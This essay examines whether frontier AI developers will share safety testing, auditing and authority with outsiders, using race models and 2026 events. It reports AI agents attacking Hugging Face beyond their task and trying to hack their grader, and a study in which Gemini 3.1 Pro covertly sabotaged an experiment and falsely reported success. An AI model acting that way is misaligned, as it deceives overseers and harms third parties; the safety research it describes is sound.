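# Can frontier AI developers be persuaded to adopt distributed safety approaches, and what incentives would drive them?

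## What it means to distribute AI safety

Distributed safety approaches share the work of keeping advanced AI safe, or some of the power over it, with people outside the company that builds it. Frontier developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each looks for dangers in its own models, writes its own rules about which dangers are too great, and decides for itself whether a model has passed. The question is whether these companies would let anyone else take part in that process, and what incentives would lead them to do so.

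The question is timely because the leaders of frontier AI developers now say they want outsiders involved. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulating AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role. By September, the three companies were working together to create a standards body that would write rules for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In December, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that six companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month.

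Developers have given outsiders hardly any power to make the decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives its chief executive and a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with a model. Yet in the same document Anthropic wrote that having third parties govern all the relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry.

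### Where the safety decisions fall

Making a frontier model takes enormous amounts of compute (computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres), which developers also use to run and study AI. A developer first trains the model to predict text, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. Staff often begin using early versions for their own work, including research on the next model. The developer tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping people build biological weapons or break into computer systems, adds safeguards, and decides whether to release the model. After release, the developer monitors for misuse.

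Each developer publishes a safety framework, a policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns these decisions to people who work for the company or sit on its board. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. Before a release, the leaders' group reviews written reports, assesses the remaining risk and advises management on whether it is safe enough to go ahead.

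Developers make many safety decisions before they release a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models the company meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, and it had also stopped some research workloads until it could isolate them better from the internet. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and from then on it monitored every use of Astra that involved tools, whether or not it was part of training. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

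All of those decisions came before launch, so an outside assessor (a person or organization not employed by the developer that tests its models or checks its safety work) can arrive too late to influence most of them. An assessor who first sees a model in the week before launch can judge the product, but is far too late to affect the decision to keep training it.

### Four things a developer can hand over

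"Distributed safety" has no settled definition, and writers use similar terms for different things. Leicht's *The New AI Policy Frontier* discusses "decentralised" proposals to spread AI's benefits and bargaining power among ordinary people, for instance by building tools that assist workers rather than replace them. These proposals mostly concern what sort of AI to build. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) addresses dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, even if each is safe by itself.

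It is more useful to go by what the developer gives up. It can hand over knowledge, judgement, running checks or authority.

Knowledge covers safety research, tools and reports of what went wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI promised a technical report on what it had learned from a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers could use such a report to fix the same weaknesses without suffering a breach themselves. But OpenAI would be giving rivals lessons it had learned through serious delays to its own research. It would also be documenting its mistakes while facing a class action over the breach, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

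Handing over judgement means letting someone else test the models or audit the safety work. Anthropic's policy contains a fairly detailed version. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and in some cases an external reviewer receives a fuller copy, with only legally necessary redactions, and has 30 days to comment publicly. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The developer gives up some secrecy and its monopoly on describing its own risks, but not much else. Anthropic selects the reviewer, subject to the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps choose its directors). The review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. "Highly capable" roughly means that the model could replace Anthropic's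 research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as "a very high bar".

Running checks continue while a system operates. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give an example in which one AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) has to produce a financial analysis. It sends a second agent to search for company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to run the calculations. If four companies operate the four agents, no company sees the whole job. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose controlled markets for agents, in addition to checks on each agent. These markets would have vetted gateways to outside data and require human approval before an agent's output affects real systems. A developer that joined such a market would lose some speed, some privacy about what its agents and customers do, and sole control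 of the rules. OpenAI, by contrast, currently monitors its systems internally, using its own detectors to flag problems and its own teams to respond.

Finally, a developer can hand over authority, the power to delay or stop a model. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposed body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the whole industry if needed. (FINRA is the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.) A developer under such a body would lose control of its launch dates, which may be what it values most in a close race. No developer has yet given that control to a body of this kind. OpenAI (2025) points to a board committee that can delay a release over safety concerns, but the committee is made up of OpenAI's own directors, so the authority stays inside the company.

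In practice, a developer can hand over some of these four things and keep the others. Anthropic's reviewer could publish a damning verdict and the company could still release the model the next morning, because the reviewer has the authority to judge the model but not to stop it. A regulator that can stop a model, but has only the information the developer chooses to send, will seldom find a reason to use that power.

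### Open weights and scattered computers

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, lets anyone with the hardware run and alter the model. People sometimes take distributed safety to mean releasing open weights in this way. A release does spread some knowledge, since outside researchers can study the model without asking permission, but it gives no one else authority over the decision to release, which the developer may have made entirely alone. Afterwards nobody, including the developer, has the power to stop the model. Asawa and Gonzalez, who want AI research to be far more open, concede in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that no one can currently enforce safeguards on open weights after a broad release.

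Developers can also share safety work while keeping model weights private. Asawa and Gonzalez suggest giving trusted researchers secure access to a model's internals, under rules the developer does not write. They also point to medicine, where drug companies develop their own products but are not solely responsible for validating and approving them.

Distributing safety is also different from training a model on scattered computers, because the location of the chips doesn't determine who can block a decision about the model. A developer can split a training run among data centres on three continents and still have one chief executive decide everything about it. A model trained in a single building might need a regulator's permission before its owner can switch it on.

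### From announcement to obligation

Companies announce more than they do, so it helps to ask how far an arrangement has got. There are four stages.

1. Announced: the company has promised the arrangement in public and has yet to carry it out. The auditors mentioned above were at this stage in early December 2026. They stem from the Joint Commitment, a voluntary pledge that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, date to 29 September, and Stan notes that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work. The proposed standards body, which Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes as a plan, is at the same stage.
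2. Done once: an outsider has actually received the information, run the test or used the power, with no assurance of a second time. Anthropic calls its external reviews "an experiment". A first completed review would get it this far.
3. Done routinely: the arrangement operates on a schedule or with every model, so that outsiders notice when it lapses. OpenAI publishes findings under its safety framework with each frontier release, and by the spring of 2025 it could list six examples, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.
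4. Binding: the company cannot drop the arrangement without someone else's consent or a penalty. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. It cannot rewrite the statutes.

The Joint Commitment and companies' own safety frameworks can look binding, but neither is. President Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism behind the phrase, which leaves it at the first stage. The confusion is more understandable with safety frameworks, because they use the language of commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy pointed out that the company had always been able to revise it,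 and regretted the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Anthropic put five versions into effect between February and July 2026. Some of those changes expanded outside oversight. In April, for example, Anthropic let its trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. But a company can remove such provisions by revising its policy again.

The stages measure how firm an arrangement is, not how much it gives outsiders. A binding duty to publish a document may give them less than a voluntary audit with full access.

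### The case for and against

One argument for distributing safety work is that a single checker has blind spots, and no one else is there to catch what it misses. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor some training runs that used tools. We can't know whether an outsider would have objected, but one would at least have had the chance. Tomašev and colleagues say of layered defences in general that the layers help if they fail for different reasons. Three auditors who all run the developer's own tests are therefore not much better than one at catching what the developer misses.

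Self-interest can also distort a company's safety decisions. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the breach and that the company ignored them, while executives pressed for faster testing. If that is right, the company already knew of the concerns, and the problem was that the people weighing them also had a schedule to keep. Anthropic's log of policy changes contains a milder case. In 2024 the company reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It judged that this and its other lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed work. Each step may have been reasonable, but outsiders have only the company's word for that, because the same company set the rule, missed it, assessed the miss and then relaxed the rule.

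Distributing safety work also matters for legitimacy. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that frontier developers know the most about the dangers but also stand to gain from regulation that shuts out competitors, so it would be naive to take their advice at face value. Even a sound warning from them is therefore less credible than it should be, but independent experts could check it. The benefit depends largely on who is included, since sharing power among the leading developers does little to reassure the rivals left out. When the three leading developers began planning a shared body, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel", The Straits Times reported.

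The most obvious risk, however, is leaks. A full account of a model's risks can reveal how the developer trained it or show attackers where its safeguards are weak, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Anthropic holds reviewers to confidentiality but leaves them free to criticise. That seems workable with a few carefully chosen assessors, but less so with a large industry body that includes competitors.

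The more serious objection to sharing authority is that it is slow. Anthropic gives an external reviewer 30 days to comment. By contrast, when OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects its staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A committee of several organisations could not meet that deadline case by case, but it could set the rule in advance and check later that the developer followed it. This suggests that outsiders can contribute more to planned decisions, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model, than to emergency ones.

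Finally, sharing responsibility for safety can leave no one responsible. Tomašev and colleagues refer to the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone to account when many parties contribute to an outcome. They are writing about networks of AI agents, but the problem applies just as well to people. A developer may check a model less carefully because an auditor is coming, and the auditor may assume that the developer has already checked it. Anthropic's present arrangement mostly avoids this because reviewers comment and two named people decide. A standards body that could hold back a model would need an equally clear rule about who is accountable for the models it allows to be released.

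## How competition shapes a developer's choice

A developer gives something up when it shares safety work, and how much depends partly on its rivals. The safety tax is the time, money or performance that a developer loses by taking a precaution. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes what goes into it. A careful company spends more on testing and on research into possible harms. It may have to weaken a product, as when a carmaker caps the speed of a self-driving car, or decline to build a lucrative one. It may also lose the advantage of being first.

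An extra month of testing costs a company a month's revenue. If it has a close competitor, it may also lose customers, along with the researchers and computing capacity that tend to go to whoever is ahead. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, point out that being first may not always be an advantage, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If latecomers benefit enough from this, developers have little reason to rush. The paper analyzes the more pessimistic case, in which going first brings at least a moderate benefit.

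### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small, a team can overtake a more capable rival by skimping on safety.

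The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Consider a team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. On the other side, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

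s = µ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Nobody in the story is reckless. Every team would hate a disaster, and with enough rivals they all cut corners regardless.

In the formula, safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when µ = 2.

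| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Teams have a reason to skimp on safety if they know they are weak, or if they are leading and know a rival is close behind. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a larger lead allows more caution. More rivals usually raise the risk. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams lower it, because only weak teams gamble on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

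The damage here comes from information about capability, so it does not follow that developers should keep everything secret. An outside assessor who publishes a ranking of model performance may well show a company that its rival is dangerously close. Reporting that the rival has installed its safeguards gives the company quite different information. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out such reports, because its teams can neither inspect one another nor make agreements.

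The percentages are also not forecasts, because the model has a single race with a finish line, whereas real developers release one AI system after another. Askell and colleagues think the pressure persists in a race without an end, as long as several companies are competing to stay ahead and none has an entrenched lead.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. Askell and colleagues describe a similar commitment from 2018, when OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, and to start assisting that project.

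### Two companies and an outside check

For Askell and colleagues, the race is a collective action problem: all the companies would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to gain by not doing so. They say a company "cooperates" if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety. It can go on competing over everything else. The company will cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

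where p is its estimate of the chance that the rival cooperates. The payoffs are a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it refuses while the rival cooperates, and d if neither does.

A developer is therefore more likely to cooperate under five conditions, which Askell and colleagues call high trust (it thinks others are likely to cooperate, so p is high), shared upside (it gains a lot if everyone cooperates, a), low exposure (it loses little if it cooperates and others don't, b), low advantage (it gains little if others cooperate and it doesn't, c) and shared downside (everyone does badly if nobody cooperates, d).

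An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Two AI companies each expect to earn 50. Either can let outsiders check its safety work. If only one does, the delay and expense shift 20 from that company to its rival. A company that accepts checks also saves 8 in accident losses, and its rival saves 6 because the industry faces less public backlash. Each cell below gives company A's payoff, then company B's.

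| | B accepts checks | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts checks | 64 / 64 | 38 / 76 |
| A refuses | 76 / 38 | 50 / 50 |

A earns 12 more by refusing whatever B does, with 76 rather than 64 if B accepts and 50 rather than 38 if B refuses. This is because accepting saves A 8 but loses it 20 to its rival. B's payoffs are the same, so both refuse and earn 50 each, although each would earn 64 if both accepted.

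Trust between the two chief executives can't help until the payoffs change. Even if each were certain that the other would accept the checks, each would still earn 12 more by refusing.

One remedy is to penalize any company that refuses by more than 12. With a penalty of 15, a company that refuses gets 61 if its rival accepts and 35 if its rival refuses, while a company that accepts gets 64 or 38. Each company does better by accepting, whatever it expects the other to do, so both accept. Askell and colleagues believe similar pressure keeps drug companies, which also profit from speed, from racing to the bottom on safety. Regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them. They expect the pressure on AI companies to be weaker, because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, many of the harms fall on people who never bought it, and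 the worst accidents might cost more than any company could pay.

Another remedy is an agreement in which each company accepts checks only if its rival does, and an outsider verifies compliance. A company that signs can drop the checks if its rival refuses them, which leaves it with 50 rather than 38. If both accept, each gets 64, so signing is safe and probably profitable. The agreement depends on the verifier, since a company that secretly cheated would get 76. Suppose that whenever the verifier catches cheating, it does so early enough that both companies go back to 50. Cheating is then worse than complying, on average, once the chance of being caught exceeds 12/26, or about 46%. In this example, at least, the verifier would not need to be very reliable.

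A penalty works less well if it falls only on a lone refuser. Public embarrassment is often like this, since a company that rejects checks its rival has accepted looks bad, but if both reject them, people may assume that is how the industry works. With a penalty of 15, a lone refuser earns 61, so each company prefers to accept if the other does. If neither accepts, each keeps its 50, and the first to accept would drop to 38. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate only if the other does.

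A company's decision now depends heavily on whether it trusts its rival to accept. It should accept only if it thinks the chance of that is greater than 12 divided by the penalty. This threshold is 80% for a penalty of 15 and 40% for a penalty of 30. If the threatened embarrassment is mild, two well-meaning companies can therefore wait indefinitely for each other to accept.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause if a model fails. The versions match these remedies quite well. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary, and public pressure is the penalty for not doing it. In another, the developers agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions. A third adds a single auditor who tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. In the strongest, the law requires both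 the tests and the pause.

Real companies interact repeatedly, which should encourage cooperation because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would leave less time for retaliation, making the race more like a single round. They also point out that companies can cooperate to different degrees, that they may disagree about whether someone has broken a deal, and that a company can defect unintentionally by failing to foresee the consequences of investing little in safety.

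### The pause Anthropic no longer promises

In its first safety framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI recounts. The promise did not depend on what anyone else did.

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a unilateral safety commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME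 that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

That is very close to the reasoning in the two-company example, but competition wasn't Anthropic's only reason. In announcing the change, Anthropic also admitted that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Some of the safeguards were also beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible", so keeping a promise to pause until such security was in place might have meant stopping altogether.

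Anthropic had met the previous level's requirements alone, at what it considered a reasonable cost, but it withdrew the promise before it faced much higher costs.

The February policy replaced the promise with three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
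- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic's commitment for when it is ahead resembles the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which can be cautious because of its lead. Its commitment to match careful competitors is like an agreement to be careful only if the others are, except that only Anthropic has made it. Neither commitment applies in a close race where one serious rival is careless, which is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The remaining commitment does not require Anthropic to delay anything in that situation.

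The matching commitment is also hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence about all the relevant competitors. If there were five, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five met it would be about 33%. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to know whether one of these scenarios applies. Rivals are unlikely to show one another their internal safety work, so outside assessors with access to several companies may be the only ones who could supply that information.

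Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes its precautions depend on what other developers do. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. Such a clause makes a company less likely to be the only careful one, but one careless release can then lead several companies to loosen their precautions.

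Anthropic lost some trust over the change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard any AI company's safety promises as worthless. He also asks why any other company should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Askell and colleagues describe both trust and distrust between companies as self-reinforcing, so a broken promise can do damage even when the company had good reasons for breaking it.

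Voluntary promises already had a patchy record. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the White House since 2023. On average, the companies earned only a little over half the available points, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on securing their model weights. The scores rest on what companies disclosed, so some that scored zero may have secured their weights without saying so. Still, weight security is expensive and hard for outsiders to see, so one would expect companies to do worst at keeping promises about it when there is no penalty for breaking them.

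### The calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI promised to report on the breach. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

OpenAI slowed down before its rivals acted. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that it moved resources to safety along with its August training pauses. OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face as one of two recent developments that had underlined the growing risks, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). It sought to involve its rivals only afterwards. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) wrote in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears,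 pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers.

The next day Amodei published his essay. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, because AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI since roughly the summer. The Hugging Face attack also made him worry that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly might take over the entire internet. He wanted every frontier developer to act as if the incident had been its own.

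Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, without waiting for other companies to do the same. It left limits on pace to an agreement among companies, and Amodei wrote that some forms of such an agreement are legally difficult and would need government support. This division makes sense in the two-company example, because a company can let evaluators in without slowing down much, but if it slows down alone, its rivals gain time on it.

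Amodei's main rivals all endorsed his essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier". Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also acknowledged that the shift towards safety would have a downside, but thought it worth accepting to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

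An endorsement on social media requires little of a company. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Members of Congress were pressing for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. If the companies were responding to that threat, they were behaving much like the two companies facing a penalty for refusal. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, everyone would know their stance was a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that serve the companies they are meant to restrain) or an election-season stunt.

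Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time. His point has some force even if Amodei is sincere, because a slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader best.

Anthropic has since partly met Sacks's challenge. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. In the meantime, it moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also held back full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. Amodei described the training delay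 as proactive, not a response to an incident.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei, its chief executive, recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributes the shorter wait to the need to balance safety against investors' pressure to release models. Amodei says that the wait may get longer, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

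OpenAI had already delayed training in August, though Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, dates the delay to September. Since then, it has mostly proposed measures for all developers. In October, Altman described to employees three ideas that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would find it hard to pace AI, and even harder to get every frontier developer to agree on how. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards and for evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

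Lotz describes delays by Anthropic and OpenAI during the slowdown at the end of November, but mentions none by Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI. Google DeepMind did join the other two leading developers in planning a standards body, which is a smaller commitment than stopping a training run.

Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted delays that a company in the two-company example would have refused, and there are several possible reasons. OpenAI had just had an accident, which makes precautions look more valuable. If the saving in the example rose from 8 to more than 20, a company would accept checks even if its rival didn't. Anthropic was ahead and could give up some of its lead. Both companies had reason to fear legislation, and the people who run them may also care what happens. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers only to study the worst case, and they don't find the assumption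 plausible. Outsiders can't easily separate these motives. But the delays so far have been short, and each company can still end its own at any time.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains how this "race to the top" is supposed to work. A company publishes its safety techniques and others adopt them. Its good practices attract talented people, and rivals copy those practices to compete for staff. Its published risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry.

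Amodei's best evidence is about hiring. Many recruits have told Anthropic that they joined because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of a practice spreading among developers. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. At least a dozen companies now have one. Some also copied Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later required frontier developers to publish such frameworks, so one company's voluntary practice helped create a legal duty for its competitors.

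The original numbers in the two-company example leave out this benefit. If accepting outside checks brought a company recruits and customers worth more than 12, it would accept the checks even if its rival refused. A company that wants outside evaluation to spread therefore has a good reason to advertise it to job applicants.

However, the safety practices that spread most easily seem to be those that demand the least of a company. A company can write a framework without delaying a product. The promise to pause was the most demanding part of the original framework, and Anthropic itself dropped it. Embedded evaluators will be a better test of the argument, since they have to see things a company would prefer to keep private.

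Anthropic's own participation may also make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ = 2, full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, adding a third team to a race between two raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%. A company that joins for the sake of safety has to improve its rivals' behaviour enough to offset that added risk. The model doesn't include the influence of a good example, so it can't show whether Anthropic has done this. Amodei admits to "a real tension" because being in front gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also accelerates the field.

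Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the bargain is worthwhile. He argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead a race on safety, and that it draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a poor trade if the "top" of the safety race is still far below what safety requires. He also points to Amodei's concession that the strategy works to some extent from second place, which makes it harder to justify staying in front. He likes the hiring effect but suspects that some of it is noise, since candidates who want to fit in may say what they think the company wants to hear.

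### Developers in China

Even if every American company agreed, Chinese developers might not. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley argued in September that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up, and Berkowitz observed that nobody in China had similar doubts.

Amodei largely accepts this as a limit. He wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model faces much the same limit when all developers know one another's capabilities, since the size of its lead determines how cautious it can be without falling behind.

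Even if companies can slow down only so far, they still have reason to take some precautions. In the two-company example, mutual checks raise each company's payoff from 50 to 64. If a foreign rival refuses the checks and takes business from both companies as a result, they are still better off with the agreement as long as each loses less than 14 to the rival. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to restrain China. Amodei wants the American government to keep export controls in place while it seeks cooperation with China on safety.

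The force of the objection therefore depends on what a developer is asked to do. A six-week delay in training can shorten its lead by up to six weeks. An evaluator who sits with the staff and reads their safety records may barely shorten it, and a report that helps other companies fix a security hole need not shorten it either, if the companies keep the report away from attackers. The objection is much stronger against long pauses and against promises that depend on everyone's good behaviour. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors applies only if all developers with highly capable models are careful, so a single Chinese developer with such a model and weak safeguards would release Anthropic from it.

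## Sharing safety research, tools and incident reports

A developer usually loses little when a rival uses its safety work. A filter that blocks requests for help with nerve agents works just as well for its inventor after five other companies have copied it. The inventor also gains, because an accident at any of those companies could bring public anger and new laws on the whole industry. In the two-company example, each company gained 6 when its rival took care. Sharing a good safety method with the rival is one way to get that 6 without the delay that made outside checks so unattractive.

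Sharing knowledge is the easiest way for developers to distribute safety work, and they already do a fair amount of it, but they disclose much less about their own failures.

### Papers and tools

The simplest way to share safety work is to publish it, and companies sometimes publish doubts about their own products. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that Anthropic's models might act against people's wishes in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models.

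Developers also give away software. Anthropic's Petri, for example, is an open-source tool for testing how a model behaves as an agent. A researcher describes a situation, such as a company whose AI assistant discovers fraud. An AI "auditor" then acts out the situation with the model over many turns, and researchers read the transcripts for bad behaviour.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test models from six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In one invented scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked at Google DeepMind on an experiment it had objected to. It secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would do nothing, reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted the change only when asked directly. Gemini covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while the other 11 models did so in 1 of their 220 combined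 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these results as a ranking, because they had refined the scenario by trying it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Researchers from Anthropic, two outside research groups and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, wrote the paper. They used an OpenAI model to classify the results and published all 240 transcripts, so Google could study the failure without having to find it first.

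In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, which helps researchers examine what happens inside the company's open-weight Gemma models. In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that sort content according to a policy the user writes.

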